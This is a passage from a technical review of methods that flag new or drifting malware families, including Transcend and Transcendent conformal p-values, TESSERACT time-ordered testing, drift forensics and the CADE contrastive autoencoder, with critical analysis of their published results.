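A second network, trained to distinguish the mixture from the known files, estimates the left side. For files that could only be known, the last term is zero, so averaging the left side over them gives $\pi_{\text{mix}}$. Subtraction and division then give the ratio.

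The division magnifies estimation errors when new families are rare. Suppose 98% of the mixture is known and the left side is 1.02 for some file. The ratio is then $(1.02-0.98)/0.02=2$. If the network had estimated 1.00 instead, the ratio would be 1. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies the error of 0.02 by 50, which changes the ratio by 1. Overlap between new and old families also makes the estimate of $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ too high, because the last term is no longer zero for files that were assumed to be certainly known but could belong to a new family.

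Even a good estimate describes only the unknown files already in the mixture. One test used CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, as the known data. The learned ratio gave the best result on five of seven collections when the unfamiliar images in training and testing came from the same source. When they came from different sources, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, and a version of the rule that used no outside images was best in the other seven. The share of unfamiliar images in the training mixture also differed between the two experiments, so the change of source may not explain the whole gap. The second experiment is closer to the malware case, because the unknown files a team has already collected come from earlier families than the ones it still has to catch.

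## Transcend and Transcendent: rejecting malware predictions with conformal p-values

The combined rule for errors and novelty needs an estimate of what unknown files look like. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) needs no such estimate because it compares each new file only with known examples of the class the classifier predicted. If the file is more unusual than nearly all of them, the system rejects the prediction. The method works with an existing classifier and can use almost any score the classifier produces. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduces Transcendent, a version fast enough for hundreds of thousands of apps.

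### From a nonconformity score to a p-value

The method starts with a nonconformity measure, a function $A$ that takes a set $B$ of earlier examples and a new example $z$ and returns a number for how different $z$ is from the set:

$$\alpha_z=A(B,z).$$

If the classifier assigns files to the nearest family centre, the measure can be the distance to that centre. With a random forest, it can be the share of decision trees that vote against the predicted family. With a neural network, it can be the negative of the predicted family's probability.

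A distance of 7 may be ordinary in a family with many variants and extreme in a uniform one. Conformal evaluation, the statistical core of Transcend, therefore converts the score into a p-value, which is the share of calibration examples from the predicted class that are at least as unusual as the new one. If $S$ holds their scores,

$$p_z=\frac{|\{\alpha\in S:\alpha\ge\alpha_z\}|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose the classifier labels a new file Zeus, and the calibration set contains 20 Zeus files. The new file lies 7.2 units from the centre of the family, one calibration file lies 8.1 units away, and the other 19 are closer than 7.2. The p-value is the fraction of calibration files at least as far out as the new one, which is 1/20, or 0.05. If the threshold for Zeus is 0.10, the system rejects the prediction. With a second such file, the p-value would be 0.10 and the system would accept the prediction,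 because it rejects only values below the threshold. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, includes the new file itself in the count. In the first case this gives 2/21, or about 0.095, and the system still rejects the prediction.

With 20 calibration files, p-values change in steps of 0.05. With nine, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.11, so a threshold of 0.10 would reject only files more unusual than all nine. Many of the Android families that Bai and colleagues collected contain nine files or fewer, even before any are set aside for calibration.

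The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, and so on which files the chosen measure ranks as more unusual. For a linear support vector machine, Barbero and colleagues use the negative of the distance from the boundary between the classes, so files near the boundary count as unusual. If the 20 calibration files lie between 0.5 and 3 units from the boundary, a new file at 0.4 gets a p-value of 0, while one at 10 gets a p-value of 1, although no calibration file lies near it. As Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) note in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, a file far from the known classes can also lie far from the boundary, and Transcendent then treats it as typical. This is the open-space problem again, and measuring distance from the class centre, as CADE does, would avoid it.

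### Credibility, confidence and a threshold for each class

Transcend computes two numbers from the p-values. Credibility is the p-value for the class the classifier chose. Confidence, which has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, gives an example with two classes whose p-values are 0.32 and 0.08. If the classifier chose the first class, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92.

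Some invented cases show how the two numbers can diverge:

| p-value of chosen class (credibility) | Highest other p-value | Confidence | Likely situation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 | The file fits the chosen class only |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | The file fits two classes |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | The file fits no known class |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.60 | The file fits a class the classifier did not choose |

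A file from a new family may well look like the third row, where confidence is nearly perfect because no other class fits either. A system that used only confidence would accept it. Low credibility could reveal something new, whereas low confidence is a sign of ambiguity between known classes.

To set the thresholds, the operator computes p-values for the calibration set and compares those of correct and incorrect predictions. Each class gets its own threshold. One simple choice is the first quartile of the p-values of correct predictions, which sacrifices about a quarter of the correct predictions for that class. Transcend and Transcendent can also search for the thresholds that maximise some measure of performance on accepted predictions, subject to a limit on rejections. For malware detection the usual measure is the F1 score,

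$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious files the classifier detects, $FP$ the number of benign files it calls malicious and $FN$ the number of malicious files it calls benign.

Jordaney and colleagues tried every combination of thresholds on a grid. With ten candidate thresholds for each of eight families, this would take 100 million trials. Barbero and colleagues draw the combinations at random instead. In a two-class comparison, the random search matched the grid's F1 score of 0.99 after 10,000 trials, instead of the grid's 1,317,520.

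Both searches see only mistakes among known classes, so they cannot tell the operator how low the credibility of a new family will be.

### A guarantee that assumes no new families

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The user picks an error level $\varepsilon$, and the set includes every known class whose p-value is above $\varepsilon$. Under the method's assumptions, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. (Barbero and colleagues print "no more than", which reverses the guarantee.)

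The guarantee holds if the new file and the calibration files from its true family are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival was equally likely. When we rank all these files from most to least unusual, the new file is then equally likely to take any place. It has at most a 10% chance of being among the most unusual 10%, so with $\varepsilon=0.10$ the set excludes the true label at most 10% of the time.

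If a file belongs to a new family, the calibration set has no files from that family to rank it against. Conformal prediction therefore needs a second assumption, a closed world, in which every new file belongs to a class seen in training.

With $\varepsilon=0.10$ and p-values of 0.05 and 0.02, the prediction set is empty. In a closed world an empty set must be wrong, because the true label is always one of the known classes. Conformal evaluation treats the low p-values as a sign that one of the assumptions has failed. It also uses the original classifier's label, while conformal prediction picks the class with the highest p-value when a single label is required.

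Barbero and colleagues checked whether this change matters by testing CP-Reject, a rejection method that follows conformal prediction more closely. On Android apps that drifted over time, its F1 scores were similar for accepted predictions, rejected predictions and both combined, so its rejections were of little use. It did much better on PDF files that changed little over the test period.

However, Barbero and colleagues go too far when they read low credibility as a high probability that a file has drifted. About 10% of ordinary files get p-values below 0.10 by construction. In the earlier stream of 10,000 files, a threshold of 0.10 for every family would reject about 980 of the 9,800 files from known families. Even if it also rejected all 200 files from unknown families, these would make up only 17% of the rejected files. A low p-value also doesn't show which assumption has failed, because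 a repacked trojan from a known family and a file from a new family may both have a credibility of 0.01.

### Transcend's test with a withheld family

The 2017 work includes one experiment on a family absent from training. The data, from a Microsoft malware classification contest, contained eight families of Windows malware. Jordaney removed the family Tracur, trained a classifier on the other seven and then ran it on Tracur files. Ahmadi and colleagues had built this classifier for the contest data using decision trees. The nonconformity measure was the negative of the probability that the classifier assigned to each family.

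The classifier labelled 358 of the Tracur files as Vundo, 140 as Kelihos_ver1, six as Kelihos_ver3 and five as Lollipop. These add up to 509 files, although the dataset contains 751 from Tracur. The files' p-values were close to zero for all seven families, but their probabilities were higher, some above 0.5. In a separate plot of files from the seven known families, each file had a high p-value for its own family and low ones for the rest.

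A p-value can be much lower than a probability because it compares the file with known members of the family. Suppose a Tracur file gets a probability of 0.60 for Vundo. A probability threshold of 0.5 would accept the prediction. But if 99% of the Vundo calibration files have a probability above 0.60, the p-value is 0.01, and almost any p-value threshold would reject it. Files from a new family could still be accepted if they got a probability of 0.99 for Vundo.

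The Tracur result is encouraging but incomplete. Transcend shows the distributions of p-values without choosing a threshold, and doesn't report what share of Tracur files or of known files the system would reject. The experiment also withholds only one family, and Tracur may be unusually easy to tell apart from the other seven.

### The 2017 Android test

Transcend's other experiment reports rejection figures, but for a different task, telling malicious Android apps from benign ones. The underlying classifier was Drebin, which many later studies also use. Drebin represents an app as a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app contains a particular component, such as a permission or a web address. A linear support vector machine gives every component a weight, adds up the weights of those present and calls the app malicious if the total exceeds a threshold. In its original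 evaluation, Drebin detected 94% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1%. The weights become outdated, though, as web addresses and similar details change.

Jordaney trained Drebin on 123,435 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. The test used 4,500 apps of each kind from Marvin, a collection that runs to 2014. Transcend set its thresholds on separate calibration data.

| Outcome in the test | Without rejection | With Transcend |
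|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious apps detected | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| Malicious apps accepted as benign | 2,890 | 504 |
| Malicious apps rejected | 0 | 2,386 |
| Benign apps accepted as benign | 4,498 | 4,257 |
| Benign apps called malicious | 2 | 2 |
| Benign apps rejected | 0 | 241 |

Recall, the share of accepted malicious apps that the classifier detects, rose from 0.36 to 0.76, and the F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The system detected no additional malicious apps. Both scores rose because they exclude rejected apps, and the system rejected 2,386 malicious apps that the classifier had missed. The practical gain is that these apps were quarantined instead of passing as safe.

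The classifier would have misclassified 91% of the 2,627 rejected apps. Half of the test apps were malicious, a far higher share than in an app store. If 10% had been malicious and the rejection rates for each class had stayed the same, the classifier would have misclassified only about 52% of the rejected apps.

Barbero and colleagues also found that the training and test apps in the 2017 study came from two different collections, so some of the differences between them may have come from how the creators gathered the apps. They measured how far apart the feature distributions of the training and test malware were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. It was 696.66 in the 2017 data and averaged 189.55 in a collection drawn from one source over five years. The 2017 test had exaggerated drift, which probably made the drifting apps easier to spot.

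### Testing in time order

Barbero and colleagues designed their test with the framework from *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018). Published F1 scores for Android malware detection had reached 0.99, and Pendlebury and colleagues argued that unrealistic test designs had inflated such figures. They identified two kinds of bias, in time and in the mix of classes, and re-examined three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

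The rule against the first bias is that every training app must be older than every test app:

$$\text{time}(x_i)<\text{time}(x_j)\quad\text{for all training apps }x_i\text{ and test apps }x_j.$$

Researchers often split their data into training and test sets at random. If a family first appears in 2017, a random split of apps from 2014 to 2018 will put some of its members in the training set. The rest of the family is then already known to the classifier at test time, although in real use the whole family would have been new to it. A random split can therefore remove the cases that a rejection system is supposed to catch.

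The second bias arises when the share of malware differs between the test data and the wild. Jordaney cites estimates of that share for Android between 6% and 18.8%. TESSERACT also summarises performance over time as the area under the plot of monthly scores, which amounts to an average over the test period, scaled so that a perfect score in every month gives 1.

To test Transcendent, Barbero and colleagues sampled 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps (about 10% malicious) from AndroZoo, a large research archive. The apps date from January 2014 to December 2018. They used the 2014 apps to train and calibrate Drebin, then tested it month by month on the remaining 48 months without retraining.

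The classifier labelled each app either malicious or benign. If it labelled an app from a new family malicious, the label was correct and accepting it was the right outcome. The test therefore measures how well Transcendent catches errors in malware detection, not how well it recognises new families, and it provides no figure for unknown recall.

### Three cheaper ways to get the p-values

The classifier that scores a calibration example should not have been trained on it, or the example will look more typical than a new file would. The original Transcend removes one training example at a time, retrains the classifier on the rest and scores the removed example. Drebin takes about ten minutes to train on the 2014 apps, so Barbero and colleagues estimate that a full run would need 1.9 years of processor time. They propose three shortcuts.

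The approximate transductive evaluator removes a tenth of the training apps at a time, retrains on the rest and computes p-values for the removed apps. It pools the p-values from all ten rounds to set the thresholds, then trains a final classifier on all the training apps. The pooling works if leaving out a tenth of the apps shifts the decision boundary about as little as leaving out one.

The inductive evaluator splits the data once, training on one part and calibrating on the other. It is the fastest evaluator, but it calibrates on only a fraction of the data, and its quality depends on which examples happen to fall in each part.

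The cross-conformal evaluator also makes ten splits but keeps all ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set and thresholds. A new app goes to all of them, and the system accepts a prediction if more than half accept it. The operator can change the required number of votes after deployment. When Barbero and colleagues required all ten to agree, the system eventually rejected every app.

To check that the shortcuts perform nearly as well as the original method, they ran the original on a small sample of Windows malware. It reached an average F1 of 0.97 on accepted predictions, and the three shortcuts scored between 0.94 and 1.00. But a calibration sample can be too small, as with DroidEvolver, an Android detector that compares each new app with a small buffer of earlier ones. In every test period, it rejected more correct predictions than it kept.

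### Results over 48 months

Without rejection, Drebin's performance fell below random guessing in less than a year. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 48 months and the processor time for each evaluator.

| | Approximate transductive | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Processor time (hours) | 46.1 | 11.5 | about 36 |
| All predictions, no rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
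| Kept, using credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Kept, using credibility and confidence | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Kept, using plain probabilities | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected, using credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

With credibility alone, the first two evaluators kept the F1 score of accepted predictions above 0.8 for two years. Adding confidence helped the inductive evaluator a good deal but hardly changed the others.

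Barbero and colleagues had calibrated the system to reject less than 15% of apps, or about 20 a day in this collection. Rejections began near that rate and rose every year, averaging 26.45 a day over the whole test, or nearly a fifth of the apps. Limiting rejections on the calibration set therefore does not guarantee that later rejections will stay within the limit. In another run, they minimized rejections while keeping the F1 score on the calibration set at 0.8 or higher. The inductive evaluator then rejected less than 10% of apps throughout, but the F1 score of accepted predictions declined as the apps changed. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a signal to retrain, although experiments in the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) showed that even retrained classifiers may perform unevenly over time.

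The F1 scores of zero in the last row mean only that the rejected apps included no malicious app that the classifier had detected. Barbero and colleagues at one point conclude that all rejected apps would have been misclassified, but the F1 score cannot support this because it ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labels benign. In the 2017 test, the rejected apps also have an F1 score of zero, yet 241 of them were benign apps with correct labels, and an analyst would have had to examine every one.

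The large advantage over plain probabilities also needs careful interpretation. Since a p-value depends only on the order of the scores, a p-value threshold for one class is equivalent to a cutoff on the underlying score. In a further test on Windows files, Barbero and colleagues used the classifier's own probability as that score and a single calibration set, so every p-value threshold had a matching probability threshold that would have accepted exactly the same files. The p-values still gave better results, so the difference must come from where the search placed the thresholds.

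Much the same probably applies to the Android test with the inductive evaluator, because the standard way to turn a support vector machine's distances into probabilities preserves their order. The search drew thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of known files spread over this range, while probabilities tend to crowd near 1, so good cutoffs may have been harder to find for probabilities. The runs also differed in other ways, since the inductive evaluator scored 0.440 without rejection in one and 0.405 in the other. The results are good evidence for Transcendent's whole procedure, but weak evidence that a p-value detects drift that the classifier's own score misses.

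Rejecting predictions based on plain probabilities worked much better when the data were stable. On 188,955 PDF files from five weeks in 2012, this method rejected many of the wrong predictions, though Transcendent rejected more and raised the F1 score of accepted predictions to 1.0 in the best months.

### How much of the decay came from new families

A new family harms a malware detector only if the detector mistakes its members for benign apps. Chow, Kan and colleagues investigated how often this happened in the Transcendent data in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023). They collected new antivirus reports and used AVClass2 to sort the malware into 177 families. They kept only the five largest families, after checking that the classifier's performance declined similarly on this smaller set.

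Their baseline was a linear support vector machine trained on the first six months. For each later month they trained another classifier, which they call an oracle, on the same apps plus half of that month's apps. They tested both on the other half. If the oracle did much better, the month contained something the baseline had not learned from the early data. The gap grew fastest in months 25, 31 and 52.

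A second oracle, which was given the month's malware but none of its benign apps, did about as well as the first, so changes in benign apps had little to do with the decline. In month 25, the extra malware that the first oracle detected came from Airpush, a family already in the training data. In months 31 and 52, it came from both Airpush and Dnotua, a family with no samples in the first six months. When Chow and colleagues added Dnotua apps from around month 31 to the early training data, performance improved greatly over the test period, though it still dropped in places. No operator could have added these apps in advance, but the improvement confirms that the missing family was a major cause of the decline.

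They also trained a separate classifier for each family, using apps from that family and benign apps, and measured the share of the family's later apps that it detected. Each family's training apps came from the first six months of the data, except Dnotua's, which came from the first months in which that family was common.

| Trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
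| Dowgin | 84.0% | 1.1% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Dnotua | 54.1% | 98.7% | 41.1% | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Kuguo | 61.2% | 1.2% | 36.8% | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| Airpush | 2.9% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 51.4% | 3.0% |
| Revmob | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |

No classifier trained on another family detected more than 1.2% of Dnotua apps. One reason is that a feature typical of Dnotua, the address of Google's tag manager, appears in 88.6% of its apps but also in 39.2% of benign ones. By contrast, a classifier trained only on Dowgin, an adware family similar to Kuguo, detected 93.7% of Kuguo apps, far more than a classifier trained on early Kuguo apps did. A malware detector trained on Dowgin but not Kuguo would therefore have lost little accuracy, and Transcendent would have been right to accept most of its predictions for Kuguo apps. A family classifier trained on the same data should have rejected every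 Kuguo app.

Old families such as Airpush can also cause serious decay. A classifier trained on Airpush's early apps detected only 51.4% of its later ones, and the features that best identified the family changed over the years. Chow and colleagues attribute most of the overall decline to Dnotua and Airpush together but do not divide it between them. New families therefore explain a large share of the errors in this collection, though nobody has quantified that share.

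The analysis leaves out 172 smaller families, some of which may have been new. It also depends on labels from AVClass2, which often differ from experts' labels for Android malware. Airpush was originally the name of an advertising library that many unrelated apps include, so some of the apparent change within the family could come from new malware under an old label.

Transcendent probably rejected many Dnotua apps, because its accepted predictions stayed accurate on data in which Dnotua was a main source of errors. But Barbero and colleagues do not break down the rejections by family, so the share is unknown. An analyst reviewing the rejected apps would also have found altered Airpush apps with the same low credibility, and could not have told from the score which of the two families was new.

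## CADE: distance from known families in a learned space

Transcend's p-values are only as good as the nonconformity score used to compute them. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate neural network to measure how different two files are. The system, whose name stands for Contrastive Autoencoder for Drifting detection and Explanation, runs alongside an existing classifier. It flags files that lie unusually far from the centre of every known family, then lists the features that set each one apart.

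### Learning the distance

CADE's Android experiments represent each file as a list of about 1,340 ones and zeros. Two files from the same family can differ in many entries that have nothing to do with the family, and distances become less informative as the number of entries grows. CADE therefore compresses each file with an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $f$ turns a file $x$ into a short code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the file from that code. The Android version uses codes of seven numbers, and the network-traffic version uses codes of three.

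Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between a file and its rebuilt copy $\hat x$. The second is the contrastive loss, which compares files in pairs. The distance between the codes of files $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they share a family and 1 if they don't. Yang and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1 and the margin $m$ to 10.

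With that margin, two files from the same family add 4 to the contrastive loss if they are 2 apart and 36 if they are 6 apart, so training pulls them together. Two files from different families add 36 if they are 4 apart and nothing once they are at least 10 apart. Each known family therefore forms a tight cluster, well away from the others. No pair in the loss includes a file from an unknown family, so training does not directly control where those files end up.

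### The decision rule

CADE averages the codes of a family's training files to find its centre, then measures how far each of those files lies from it. For family $i$, let $\tilde d_i$ be the median of these distances. The median absolute deviation, $\mathrm{MAD}_i$, is the median gap between the individual distances and $\tilde d_i$, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A new file at distance $d_i$ from the centre gets the score

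$$A_i=\frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}.$$

CADE takes the smallest score over all families and flags the file if it is above 3.5. A loosely grouped family has a larger MAD, so its members can lie farther from its center before CADE flags them.

Suppose family A has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, and family B has a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5. A new file lies 1.9 from A's centre and 4.0 from B's. Its scores are $0.9/0.2=4.5$ and $2.0/0.5=4.0$. The smaller score is above 3.5, so CADE flags the file. If the file were 3.5 from B's centre instead, its score for B would be 3.0 and CADE would accept it.

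The paper describes the rule as a test for distances that are too large, but the absolute value in its algorithm also gives high scores to files that are too close. A file exactly at A's centre scores $1.0/0.2=5$ for A, and CADE flags it if it is also an outlier for B. This can happen only in families whose median distance is more than 3.5 times their MAD, and removing the absolute value would prevent it. The flaw probably had little effect on the published results, because Yang and colleagues rank flagged files by distance to the nearest centre, which puts these files at the bottom of the list.

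### Android malware with one family withheld

The main experiment used 3,317 files from eight families in the Drebin collection. Yang and colleagues left out a ninth family, Opfake, because antivirus products disagree about which files belong to it and which to FakeInstaller. This avoided unreliable labels but also removed a likely hard case, a new family that closely resembles a known one.

Each of eight runs withheld one family and trained on the oldest 80% of the other files. The test set contained the newest 20% of those files and the whole withheld family. An ordinary classifier averaged 99.8% accuracy on the known families, but only 62% on the full test set.

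The CADE paper simulates an analyst who inspects the flagged files in order, starting with the one furthest from any centre. Precision is the share of inspected files that belong to the withheld family, and recall is the share of that family found so far. The paper reports both at the point in the list where the F1 score, which combines them, is highest. Inspection effort is the number of files inspected up to that point divided by the number of unknown files in the test.

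| Method, averaged over eight Android families | Precision | Recall | F1 | Inspection effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder without contrastive loss | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

CADE did best, and the first row suggests that much of its success came from the contrastive loss. But the improvement looks smaller when compared with softmax, the simplest confidence score, which reached 0.91, well ahead of Transcend. The softmax result appears only in the supplement to *CADE*.

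An operator could not reproduce these figures directly, because finding the best stopping point requires the true labels. The figures measure how well CADE ranks files and provide little evidence about the 3.5 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 left the Android results unchanged, probably because the best stopping point came before the extra files in the ranking.

The paper reports that when Iconosys, a family of 152 files, was withheld, over 97% of the first 150 files on CADE's list belonged to it. Transcend's list covered most of the family only after 350 files, and fewer than half of those files were Iconosys.

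FakeInstaller was harder to separate from the known families. When CADE had found all 925 FakeInstaller files, precision was 82%, so the analyst would have inspected about 1,128 files, including 203 from known families. The test set had about 478 known files, so CADE had ranked roughly 42% of them above the last FakeInstaller file. Precision was still high because two-thirds of the test files were FakeInstaller. In the earlier stream of 10,000 files, with 200 unknown, the same rates would put about 4,200 known files in the queue.

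Many of these false alarms came from GingerMaster and Plankton. The training period included few files from either family, and their later variants looked different. Yang and colleagues point out that an analyst may still want to see such variants, but a large distance did not distinguish them from a new family.

### Network attacks

The second experiment used IDS2018, a public collection of simulated network traffic. Each sample is a flow, a summary of one exchange between two machines. Yang and colleagues used 66,245 benign flows and three attacks: 11,732 flows of SSH password guessing, 43,487 of a denial-of-service attack called DoS-Hulk, and 9,238 of Infiltration, in which an intruder enters through an email attachment and scans the network. They withheld each attack in turn.

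| Method, averaged over three attacks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Inspection effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder without contrastive loss | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Transcend | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| CADE | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Transcend's F1 was 0.997 with DoS-Hulk withheld, but its recall had a standard deviation of 0.47 across the three attacks, which suggests that it found nearly all of two attacks and almost none of the third. Softmax had the same average recall and standard deviation. A likely reason is that both baselines left some flows off the list given to analysts. The softmax baseline excluded flows with a probability of 1.0, and the Transcend baseline excluded those with a credibility of 1.0, so an analyst would never have reached an unknown attack that the classifier was completely certain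 about.

CADE's own result has a different weakness, because one of the features was the time of the flow, converted to milliseconds. If the simulated attacks took place at different times, a detector could separate a withheld attack from the others by its date alone. CADE's explanation of why one Infiltration flow was unlike DoS-Hulk included the timestamp among its 18 selected features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this feature has nothing to do with the attack, but they report no run without it.

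The result also depends on the margin $m$. With margins of 5, 10, 15 and 20, the average F1 on network traffic was 0.72, 0.96, 0.77 and 0.98. On the Android data it stayed between 0.91 and 0.96. A security team would have to choose the margin without examples of the next attack.

### Windows malware from a security company

Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on 20,613 Windows files from the security company Blue Hexagon, whose analysts had sorted them into 395 families. They trained on the largest 5, 10 or 15 families, using files from late August 2019 to 10 January 2020, and tested on all families seen in the following month. The test set also included Tinba and Smokeloader, two families that had often evaded existing detectors.

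| Known families | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unknown families detected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

This test is more realistic than the Android one because many unknown families appear together and all the test files are newer than the training files. With 15 known families, CADE reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for Transcend.

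However, CADE's recall fell from 98% to 80% as the number of known families rose from 5 to 15. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to new variants of known families, some of which lay further from their centres than the unknown files did. These variants push many unknown files down the list, past the best stopping point. With more known families, there are also more centres that an unknown file could fall near. Fifteen families is few for a malware classifier. Dambra and colleagues studied one with 670, and these experiments don't show how far recall would fall at that scale.

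### Was the comparison with Transcend fair?

Barbero and colleagues object that, in the CADE paper, Yang and colleagues gave Transcend an arbitrary nonconformity measure and did not use its thresholds. The second objection is sound, because Yang and colleagues ranked files from all classes in one list by their highest p-value instead of applying Transcend's separate threshold for each class.

The first complaint is weaker because the nonconformity measure, the negative of the classifier's probability, was the same one used in Transcend's own test on Tracur, though a better measure might have helped. Barbero and colleagues suggest combining the two systems by using distances in a space like CADE's as the nonconformity measure and Transcendent's thresholds to decide what to reject.

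CADE also beat Transcend at choosing files for retraining. A malware detector trained on Drebin had an F1 of 0.70 on apps from Marvin. Adding 100 labelled files selected by CADE to the training data raised this to 0.91, while adding 100 selected by Transcend raised it to 0.71. Like Transcendent's Android test, this test doesn't show how well either method recognises unknown families.

### Later tests of CADE

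In *DREAM*, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with withheld families on Drebin and on Malradar, a newer Android collection, using eight families from each and three ways of representing an app. With Drebin's lists of ones and zeros, CADE did about as well as their own system. With more complex features, such as raw sequences of program instructions, its AUROC dropped by as much as 26.5%. On average across the three representations, CADE did worse than both Transcendent and plain softmax on the Drebin apps, but better than both on Malradar.

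He et al. blame the drop on CADE's independence from the classifier. That would explain poor results at predicting the classifier's mistakes, but whether a file's family is new does not depend on the classifier. The autoencoder may instead have learned a worse space from the harder features. In a separate malware detection test, CADE's average AUROC for finding misclassified apps was 0.645, compared with 0.647 for plain probability. On apps from 2020, CADE's AUROC was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing.

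*Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025) reports a second, less favourable retest of CADE, using the same eight Drebin families and the same kind of split. The table compares CADE's F1 scores in that retest with the F1 score that flagging every file would get, calculated from the number of files in each test.

| Withheld family | Known files | Unknown files | CADE's F1 | F1 if every file is flagged |
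|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FakeInstaller | 478 | 925 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DroidKungFu | 529 | 667 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Plankton | 538 | 625 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GingerMaster | 595 | 339 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| BaseBridge | 597 | 330 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Iconosys | 632 | 152 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Kmin | 633 | 147 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| FakeDoc | 636 | 132 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

CADE averaged 0.62, far below the original 0.96 and only a little better than flagging everything. To get these scores while catching every unknown file, it would have had to flag 38% of known files with DroidKungFu withheld and between 63% and 77% in the other seven runs. If it flagged fewer known files, it must have missed some unknown ones.

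The most likely explanation for the gap is that Guldemir and colleagues scored CADE's decisions at a fixed threshold, while the original study used the best point on a ranked list. A tight training cluster has a small MAD, so a modest change in a known family can push its later files past 3.5. CADE could then rank files well and still flag far too many. But their paper doesn't give the settings used for CADE, so poor tuning could also explain the gap.

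The retest also shows a problem with using one centre per family. FakeInstaller formed two clusters in the space that Guldemir and colleagues trained. Giving each cluster its own centre reduced the average distance between a file and its centre from 1.46 to 1.07. Their system, which finds such clusters automatically and trains on triplets of files instead of pairs, averaged an F1 of 0.81.

### Which features make a file new

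A flagged file is more useful to an analyst if the system can say what is unusual about it. Explanation methods for classifiers usually look for changes that would carry a file across a decision boundary. This works badly for files far from all known families, because small changes don't bring them anywhere near the boundary. CADE looks instead for changes that move the file closer to the nearest family's centre:

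1. Find the family whose centre $c$ is nearest to the flagged file $x$.
2. Take the training file $x_c$ that lies closest to that centre as a reference.
3. Ignore the features on which $x$ and $x_c$ already agree.
4. Among the rest, search for a small set of features whose values, when copied from $x_c$ into $x$, bring the file's code close to $c$.

If $s$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the copied features, the search minimises the average of

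$$\lVert f\bigl(x\odot(1-s)+x_c\odot s\bigr)-c\rVert_2+\lambda_1\bigl(\lVert s\rVert_1+\lVert s\rVert_2\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The first part is the remaining distance, and the second penalises long explanations. Trying every combination would take far too long, so CADE learns a probability of copying each feature and adjusts these probabilities gradually.

For one FakeDoc file, the nearest family was GingerMaster, and CADE selected 42 features. Many were permissions to read, write and send text messages. Published analyses describe FakeDoc as malware that signs victims up for premium services by text message, which GingerMaster usually doesn't do. Another selected permission lets an app disable the lock screen so it can send messages while the phone is locked.

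For the flagged FakeDoc files, copying the roughly 45 features that CADE selected reduced the average distance to the nearest centre from 5.36 to 0.07, and 97.6% of the files then fell within the range of a known family. Copying the same number of random features did not reduce the distance, which averaged 5.42. For Infiltration flows, copying the selected features cut the average distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of flows came within range. The selected features therefore explained much of the distance for Infiltration, but rarely enough to account for CADE's decision to flag a flow.

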